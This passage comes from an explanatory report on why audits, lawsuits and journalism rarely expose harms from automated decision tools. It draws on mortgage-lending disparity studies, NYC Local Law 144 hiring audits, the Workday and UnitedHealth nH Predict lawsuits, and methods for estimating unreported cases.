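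CNN brought the disparity to wide attention in December 2023. Three days after it published its findings, lawyers filed a class action for two Black applicants whom Navy Federal had refused that year. The complaint cited CNN's report, according to CU Times (2024).

### The missing credit scores

Lenders objected that both analyses still left out credit scores. Lenders report the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. In a reply to The Markup that RISMedia (2021) published, the Mortgage Bankers Association said regulators had made clear that gaps in this data alone cannot be used to assess fair lending. Navy Federal told CNN that the analysis also left out applicants' cash deposits and their history with the lender, but declined to release that information.

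CNN replied that Navy Federal had listed "credit history" as a reason for less than a quarter of its refusals of Black applicants. This is weak evidence against the lender's explanation, because a poor credit score may contribute to a refusal even when the lender lists a different reason. The reporters acknowledged that they had not proved discrimination.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), economists with access to the confidential files, examined the missing information in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*. They found that minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Government underwriting software that did not consider race also approved them less often. The economists concluded that differences in risk explained most of the gap in refusals, leaving only one or two percentage points unexplained.

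Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied nearly all US mortgage applications in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024). They too found that the gaps shrank once they controlled for creditworthiness, but they judged the remaining gaps "economically meaningful". The public file therefore probably exaggerates how differently lenders treat similar applicants, though the two studies reached different conclusions about how much the remaining gaps matter.

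National averages can't show that an individual lender didn't discriminate. Navy Federal later said an outside review had attributed its gap in mortgage approvals to "non-race factors" (ABC 17 News, *Navy Federal says external review finds 'non-race factors' explained mortgage approval disparities*). Nobody can check that conclusion using the public file, because the file lacks the factors in dispute. Even if the conclusion is right, it may not rule out disparate impact, because a lender could rely on a race-neutral factor more heavily than it needs to.

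The file also doesn't record whether borrowers repaid their loans, so it cannot show which refusals were mistakes. And it cannot separate a model's errors from a loan officer's. Software largely makes the decision, but a loan officer might advise only some applicants to pay off a credit card before applying.

### Guessing race from a name and address

For credit cards, car loans and most other consumer credit, federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants their race. This makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also leaves lenders without the information an auditor needs to detect discrimination. Analysts usually estimate race from surnames, addresses and census data instead, and the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

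With only two groups, the calculation is

odds that an applicant is Black = odds based on surname × (share of all Black people who live in the area ÷ share of all White people who live there)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are White, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. If the applicant's neighbourhood contains 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans but only 1 in every 10,000 White Americans, those odds triple to 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance. The method assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

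Analysts can misclassify applicants when they convert these probabilities into racial groups. In an invented example, a lender approves 50 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of White ones. Of the applicants an analyst labels Black, 70 per cent are Black and 30 per cent are White. Of those labelled White, 90 per cent are White and 10 per cent are Black. The analyst will calculate approval rates of 59 and 77 per cent, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of the true 30.

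The error can also make a gap look too large. The method identifies Black applicants most reliably when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If these applicants are poorer than Black applicants elsewhere, the lender may refuse them more often, and an analyst who relies on them will overestimate the refusal rate for Black applicants as a whole. Weighting by the probabilities avoids assigning each person to a single group, but it does not entirely remove either problem. The method also can't establish any individual's race, which makes it hard to decide whom to compensate.

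### Confidential examinations and the 2026 rule

Bank regulators regularly examine lenders and can demand individual loan files, so they can find errors that no applicant suspects. But their findings are generally confidential, and the public may not learn of them unless a regulator brings a formal case. In its Apple Card report, the New York State Department of Financial Services said its examiners had found and corrected improper practices at other institutions during the previous year. Some of these institutions had given staff too much discretion in assessing applications. The Department named none of them, so audits may find more errors in credit than the public record suggests.

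Federal regulators now have less reason to look for disparate impact. In April 2025 the White House ordered agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that took effect in July 2026. Under this rule, the Act does not cover disparate impact. A lender can still violate the Act by intentionally using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

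The CFPB argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered unintentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, pointing out that regulators and courts had read the Act as covering such discrimination for 50 years, and that Congress had amended the law without correcting them.

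The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. One of them, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship, and Relman Colfax is among the lawyers representing them. They have relevant experience but also a financial interest, since lenders hire firms like BLDS to test for disparate impact. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reported that two more organisations filed a separate challenge in Massachusetts in October.

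Under the new rule, lenders must still explain refusals, keep records and follow the limits on asking about race. People can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some states' laws. But a credit-card company now has less federal pressure to run the kind of test that revealed Upstart's approval gap. If bank examiners also stop looking for such gaps, outsiders may not notice, because regulators published few of their findings even before the rule.

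## Why do audits seldom find these harms first?

Five explanations seem plausible. Few organisations audit their tools. Those that do usually choose the auditor and decide what it will examine. Auditors may test the software without seeing how staff use it. They may also have no record of what later proved true, so they cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones. Their findings may also stay private, as most bank examiners' findings do.

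New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best test of whether audits expose few harms only because they are rare and secret. Since July 2023, it has required many employers to have their hiring software audited every year and to publish the results. If rarity and secrecy were the only obstacles, these audits should have exposed many harms.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, sets out the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. The auditor must be independent and must compare the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

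The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.4 and 0.5, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to meet it. Under this law, an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure.

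The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool wrongly rejected anyone. Suppose 40 of the women and 50 of the men could do the job well. A tool that selects exactly those people would have the same ratio as one that selects 40 women and 50 men at random.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 50 |
| Selected by either tool | 40 | 50 |
| Able but rejected by the accurate tool | 0 | 0 |
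| Able but rejected by the lottery (on average) | 24 | 25 |

Both tools have an impact ratio of 0.8, but the lottery turns away 49 of the 90 people who could do the job. A single lottery for all 200 applicants would score close to a perfect 1.0 and reject about as many capable people.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The audit rate was similar among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, with 14 audits, or 5 per cent. The rate among employers in general may be lower, because the researchers added employers already known to have posted an audit to the list they sampled from. They probably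 missed some notices, because the students did not apply for jobs and employers may send notices to applicants directly.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a machine-learning tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the compliance rate can't be calculated either.

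For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those familiar with its drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Published audits were still scarce a year later. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for them and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

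The city agency relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A rejected applicant who never saw a notice has little reason to complain about a missing audit. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they judged enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 per cent of their test calls about the law went to the wrong place. The 17 instances concerned employers' duties under the law, not whether a tool had treated anyone unfairly.

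The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and it is unclear whether the agency has penalised anyone under the law since.

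Public bodies also rarely audit their own tools. In 2025 the Comptroller's office reported that none of the New York State agencies it examined had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy or bias, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* by BABL AI, another firm that sells audits. The Department of Motor Vehicles had its own rules for overseeing AI but exempted its face-recognition system from review. A later audit of New York City found that officials relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A tool that an agency leaves off its list is unlikely to be audited.

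Audits are scarce, and making them compulsory did little to change that. But the 116 published audits show what an auditor can find when an employer complies.

### Choosing the auditor and the data

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires and pays the auditor. Several of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed were auditing existing clients, and some also sold those clients advice. American law limits the advice that financial auditors can sell to companies they audit. Some employers had used another department of their own organisation as the "independent" auditor.

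An audit's result may depend more on the data used than on who the auditor is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the report discloses the omission. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

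When an employer has too little real data, the rules allow made-up test data. About one in six of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random numbers don't depend on sex or race, so such an audit will usually report nearly equal treatment, however biased the real tool is.

Even audits of real data had large gaps. In 83 per cent of the 116 audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. If *x* applicants are unknown and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

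selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

In the example where the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, suppose it also assessed 20 people whose sex was not recorded, all of them women. If it rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. Since the men's rate is 0.5, the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, a clear warning sign, to 1.0, no disparity, even though the published ratio is 0.8.

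By this calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

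A company that pays for an audit doesn't always control the result. Upstart's monitor publicly disputed the company's choice of model, but two of Upstart's critics had also signed the agreement that created the monitor's role. An employer in New York, by contrast, can appoint its auditor without consulting anyone who might want a different result.

### The software without the staff

Most employers rent their hiring software. The vendor holds much of the data an auditor needs, but the law places no duty on the vendor. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary in the process and that the auditing firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Other auditors encountered non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer.

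The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps when each employer has few applicants, but it hides what any one employer does. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that different companies had posted, including JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer. A reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

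Each employer also sets its own cut-off. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If 16 of the top 20 scores belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 people, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate men do, a disparity that an accurate audit would miss.

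The gap between the software and its use explains even more about the wrongful arrests, where a false match usually led to jail only after a detective skipped a check. It explains less about Michigan, where the computer could issue fraud findings on its own, or about Australia, where the Ombudsman had access to staff and documents but accepted the department's rule for calculating debts.

Local Law 144 also defines in advance which tools and which kinds of bias an audit must cover. In 2023, the federal employment regulator settled the first American case over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would probably have missed this bias, because the law doesn't require auditors to compare age groups and its definition of a covered tool leaves out software whose weights a person has set by hand.

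### No outcomes to check against

Employers face the same selective-labels problem as lenders, since they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job. This is probably one reason the law relies on impact ratios, which can be calculated without data on job performance.

Without data on outcomes, an auditor can find a disparity but can't tell which decisions were mistakes. The employer can then reply that the groups differed in experience, much as mortgage lenders point to differences in credit scores. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't contain the evidence to test that reply. Deployers in other fields could record more outcomes than they do, and the difficulty of finding them out isn't the only reason they don't.

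### Audits that nobody published

Some employers paid for an audit but did not publish the results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients with tools covered by the law had declined to post their results. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not explain why, but the reason may be that it had stopped using the tool in New York.

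Withholding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it. The fine for each violation of the law is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost a large employer far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to risk the fine.

In the first published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Employers with poor results may have chosen not to publish them, though the contrast doesn't prove it.

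Secrecy can't fully explain this, because some employers published unfavourable figures. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the 116 audits they examined. This is closer to the earlier result than it looks, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. Still, dozens of published audits contained a warning sign, and little seems to have followed. The law doesn't oblige anyone to investigate a low ratio, and a job seeker would struggle to find the audit, let alone interpret it. Students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, often without success.

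### A health score and three face classifiers

No law required two of the best-known audits of automated tools. One of them, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined the score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to obtain records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The records contained each patient's score, the data used to calculate it, and the patient's later diagnoses, test results and costs.

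The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured medical need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, the level at which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

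The algorithm worked as its designers intended, predicting the cost of patients' future care about equally well for Black and White patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were typically sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the algorithm. The maker later confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and, with the researchers' help, built a version that reduced it by 86 per cent on one measure.

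These researchers could see how ill the rejected patients were, because a hospital records patients' illnesses whether or not the algorithm selects them for extra help. Auditors of hiring or lending software lack this advantage. The hospital's records are imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients saw doctors less often, as the lower spending suggests, the true gap in health was probably wider than the researchers measured.

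In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, without records from inside any company. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one photograph collection that researchers commonly used for such tests and 86.2 per cent of another. A system's overall error rate on such a collection can be low even if it often misclassifies darker-skinned faces. If a system gets 1 per cent of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 20 per cent of darker-skinned ones, its overall error rate on a collection that is 80 per cent lighter-skinned is only 4.8 per cent.

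Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a new collection, balanced by sex and skin type, and reported the errors for each group separately. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Because they had assembled the photographs themselves, Buolamwini and Gebru knew the right answer for each one and could test the systems without the cooperation of anyone who used them. But testing this way taught them nothing about real use. The study also gives no rate of false matches, because classifying a face as female is a different task from finding it in a police database.

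Both teams could check every result against an independent answer, and both judged the tool by a standard its owner had not chosen. They were also free to publish. An auditor under Local Law 144 has no independent answers to check against, must use the city's statistic, and depends on the client to post the report.

### What audits can do that lawsuits can't

Judging audits by how many harms they exposed first can undervalue them, because the most useful ones, like Amsterdam's tests of its welfare model, can prevent harm before there is anything to sue over. Nobody knows how many such audits there are, which is a reason neither to dismiss audits nor to credit them with preventing harms that nobody has documented.

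Some benefits of Local Law 144 might also be invisible. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. That may have spared some applicants a biased tool, or the employer may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit process had at least got clients to think about using AI responsibly.

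Audits can also find and measure patterns that no single case reveals. No patient could have discovered the bias in the health score from her own case. She might have known that she was ill and had received no extra help, but not that healthier White patients had been given the same score.

Many audits were also never meant to find individual victims. A bias audit compares groups, and a laboratory test measures an algorithm. An appeal or complaint procedure is the way to find the one applicant whom a tool wrongly rejected, so it makes little sense to blame an auditor for not doing so. Problems arise when people treat a narrow audit as certifying the whole tool. Early news reports described Local Law 144 as making companies prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues also found a vendor who claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features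 were "not influenced by any biases", although the public report omitted the number of applicants in each group.

### Auditors inside AI developers

In 2026 some of the largest AI developers began to give outsiders much deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

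An evaluator who works inside a company should find it easier to get evidence than an auditor who has to negotiate with a vendor for data. Limits on the company's power to block a report also make it harder to hide a bad result. But these arrangements cover the companies that develop AI models, not the police forces or benefits offices that use automated tools on people. METR's staff at Anthropic will not learn whether a detective in Kentucky looked for other evidence before making an arrest, and no evaluator at an AI company would have had reason to examine Michigan's decision trees, which the benefits agency wrote itself.

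## What do lawsuits and journalism miss?

Someone who has lost a job, a benefit or months of freedom has a strong reason to find out why. If that person sues, a court can order the other side to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. Reporters can't compel anyone to talk, but they can request public records, obtain leaked documents and connect cases whose victims have never met. Two unfinished American lawsuits, one about hiring and one about care for elderly patients, illustrate how much these methods can uncover and how long they take.

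### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, an IT worker in North Carolina, has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 and got none of them. Some rejections arrived in the middle of the night or within an hour of his application, according to Weber (2025), in *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*. Mobley noticed that many of the employers used Workday's recruiting software. The employers could hardly have noticed this, since each knew only about its own rejection.

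Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, in June 2021. The EEOC dismissed the complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Mobley sued Workday three months later. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let him argue disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

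Court-ordered disclosure has since produced some facts that no rejected applicant could have found alone. Workday had to identify the customers that had switched on its AI features. The news outlet Dayton's BIN 1340, in a 2026 report on the plaintiffs' request for a class action, cites a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through its software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. The court also ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

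In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to give the plaintiffs suing Workday the evidence they most needed, which was Workday's own bias tests and the applicants' records. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for them in order to give legal advice. Under Workday's contract, the records belong to the employers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

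Lin upheld the ruling in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a "roadmap" and advises companies that want to keep such tests privileged to have lawyers control them from the first day. The threat of lawsuits may therefore lead companies to hide their audits more carefully.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent all affected applicants. Workday replied in November that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also said the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday added that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had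 switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because employers using Workday received about 13 applications for every job offer in 2024. Most applications would end in rejection or silence whether the software was fair or badly biased. Detecting bias would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the case has not produced those rates.

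### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The health news outlet STAT was reporting on the program by March 2023. That November, families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care their insurance should have covered. UnitedHealth is contesting the suit.

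Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Testing the program's predictions would not have revealed this pressure on the staff who used them.

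UnitedHealth asked the court to deal with the named plaintiffs first and postpone the costlier disclosure about everyone else, but the court refused (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 the court granted, at least in part, six of the seven categories of documents that the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These documents cover how the program works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement (HMP Global, *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026). The company had until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents spanning nearly a decade (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

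The plaintiffs' lawyers should therefore know far more than they did when they sued, but the public may not, because documents one side gives the other usually stay private unless somebody files them openly in court.

The best-known figure about nH Predict remains a "90% error rate". It comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If UnitedHealth had denied care 100,000 times, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate would be 0.18 per cent if all the unreviewed denials were right, and 99.98 per cent if they were all wrong.

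High reversal rates are also common elsewhere in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people. In 2023 its insurers turned down 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and that insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those appealed. These figures cover many kinds of care and include decisions made both with and without algorithms, so a high reversal rate doesn't by itself show that nH Predict is to blame.

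### Four filters

A harm from an AI tool usually has to meet four conditions before it becomes public. The person harmed has to learn that someone used the tool on them, be able to show that the result was wrong, and find a lawyer or reporter who will take up the case. The case also has to stay in public view, which it may not if a judge seals the file, the parties settle quietly or an innocent defendant pleads guilty.

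Here is an invented example. A tool wrongs 1,000 people, and 30 per cent of them learn about it. Half of those 300 can show the error, which leaves 150. One in five of the 150 finds a lawyer or reporter, leaving 30, and 80 per cent of those cases stay visible. The public hears about 24 of the 1,000, because

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.024

The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the total number of people harmed. If the public knows of 15 cases, the estimate is 15 ÷ 0.024 = 625 people. But the four chances are guesses, and changing just one can change the estimate greatly.

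| Guess changed | Chance of a case becoming public | Total implied by 15 known cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 625 |
| 1 in 16 people learn of the tool, not 0.3 | 0.005 | 3,000 |
| Half find a lawyer or reporter, not 0.2 | 0.06 | 250 |
| 1 in 20 find a lawyer or reporter, not 0.2 | 0.006 | 2,500 |

The 1 in 16 comes from Miami, where roughly that share of people arrested after face searches knew about the search. It may be the wrong figure to use, because it includes guilty people, who had less reason to ask how the police had found them. The other chances are made up, so 625 is not an estimate of actual wrongful arrests, even though the ACLU's count of them also happened to be 15 in June 2026.

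The filters can also overlap. Christopher Gatlin's public defender spotted face recognition in his police report, so having a lawyer helped him past the first filter as well as the third. Suppose 30 per cent of victims learn of the tool and 20 per cent find a lawyer, and everyone who finds a lawyer learns of the tool through the lawyer. Then 20 per cent pass both filters, but multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 gives only 6 per cent, which would make the estimate of hidden cases more than three times too high. The calculation should use the chance of passing each filter among people who passed the earlier ones, which is even harder to find out.

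So 15 known cases give only a minimum, and even a reliable total of 625 would not give a rate without a denominator.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Another method uses the overlap between two lists instead of guessing at filters. Ecologists use a version of it to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

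Suppose court files contain 10 wrongful arrests and press reports contain 12, with 8 arrests on both lists. Eight of the 12 arrests in the press also appear in the court files, so the court files seem to catch two thirds of all cases. If 10 is two thirds of the total, the total is 15:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both = 10 × 12 ÷ 8 = 15

The two lists name 14 different people between them, so the method implies that only one case is missing.

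The estimate of 15 can be far too low because the method assumes that a case in the court files is no more likely than any other to reach the press. In fact, reporters read court filings, and lawyers send them copies. If there were really 100 wrongful arrests and 10 led to lawsuits, reporters might have covered 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. The two lists would look the same, and the estimate would still be 15. If reporters had been equally likely to cover all 100 cases, about one case would have appeared on both lists, and the estimate would have been close to 100.

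It makes little difference whether the lawsuit or the news report came first. Gatlin sued a few days after the Washington Post published his story, which still put him on both lists. Being on one list may also make a person less likely to be on the other, for example if a lawyer advises a client not to talk to reporters during a case, and this would make the estimate too high. For AI harms, though, the effect of one list leading to the other is probably much larger. The method also works poorly for people who could never appear on either list, such as those who don't know about the tool and so won't sue over it or call a newspaper.

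### Which harms get through

Harms that are easy to explain and prove are more likely to pass all four filters. Most readers will understand the story of an innocent person who spent months in jail, and a bank record or work timesheet may quickly prove that person's innocence. A rejected job applicant has no such record. She would have to show that she was a stronger candidate than the people who got interviews, but she has never seen their applications.

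Small harms are easy to miss even when they add up. If a hypothetical billing program overcharged 50,000 people by $30 each, the total would be $1.5 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $30. A class action can combine the claims if the lawyers can show that the same practice affected everyone. Workday disputes that there was a common practice in its case, since each employer chooses which features to use and how to set them.

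Other harms exist only as a difference between groups, like the bias Obermeyer and colleagues measured in a health score, so no single victim has a story to tell a reporter. Journalists can find these harms if they have the records, as The Markup did with mortgages, but few tools leave public records that detailed.

Research on news coverage offers only limited help in measuring this selection. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI described in English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. It found 47,731 such effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common category, followed by legal and rights-related risks, and environmental risks came last. The mix of risks reported also varied with the news outlet's political leaning.

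These categories do not distinguish a single dramatic case from a small harm to thousands of people. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They probably missed many reports from subscription newspapers, which do much of the investigative work. And a study of published articles cannot show what newspapers left out. The corporate-fraud research by Dyck and colleagues is more direct evidence that journalists favour large cases.

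### Ten years from application to hearing

The next hearing in Mobley's case is on 9 March 2027, about ten years after he began applying. The court will decide whether he and the other plaintiffs can sue as a group, not whether the software is biased. The software has changed since Mobley sued in 2023. Two of the three features now in dispute came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

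Even if the families win the UnitedHealth case, the ruling will come too late for some of the patients. Another plaintiff, William Hull, has died, and in July 2026 his fellow plaintiffs asked the court to let his executors take his place (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). Last summer the company asked to add a new defence, more than a year after the deadline. The judge agreed and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to submit their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

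A harm can also reach court and still go unproved because a large case may take more time and money than a small legal team has to examine the evidence. Lin wrote in January 2026 that Mobley's suit could involve hundreds of millions of people. Two days before a major deadline, his lawyers had not subpoenaed any of the employers that held the applicants' data, although they had had a list of Workday's customers for three months. They also appeared not to have downloaded entire volumes of documents until months after receiving them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) questions whether they intended to invest the resources the case required. The lawyers blamed late and incomplete disclosure by Workday, which was still producing documents.

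Victims often gain little when a harm is exposed. Of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, 51 per cent led to some communication from those responsible, such as an apology or explanation. Compensation was mentioned in only 6 per cent, and a product or feature was withdrawn in 4 per cent. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because companies can pay people or fix software without announcing it.

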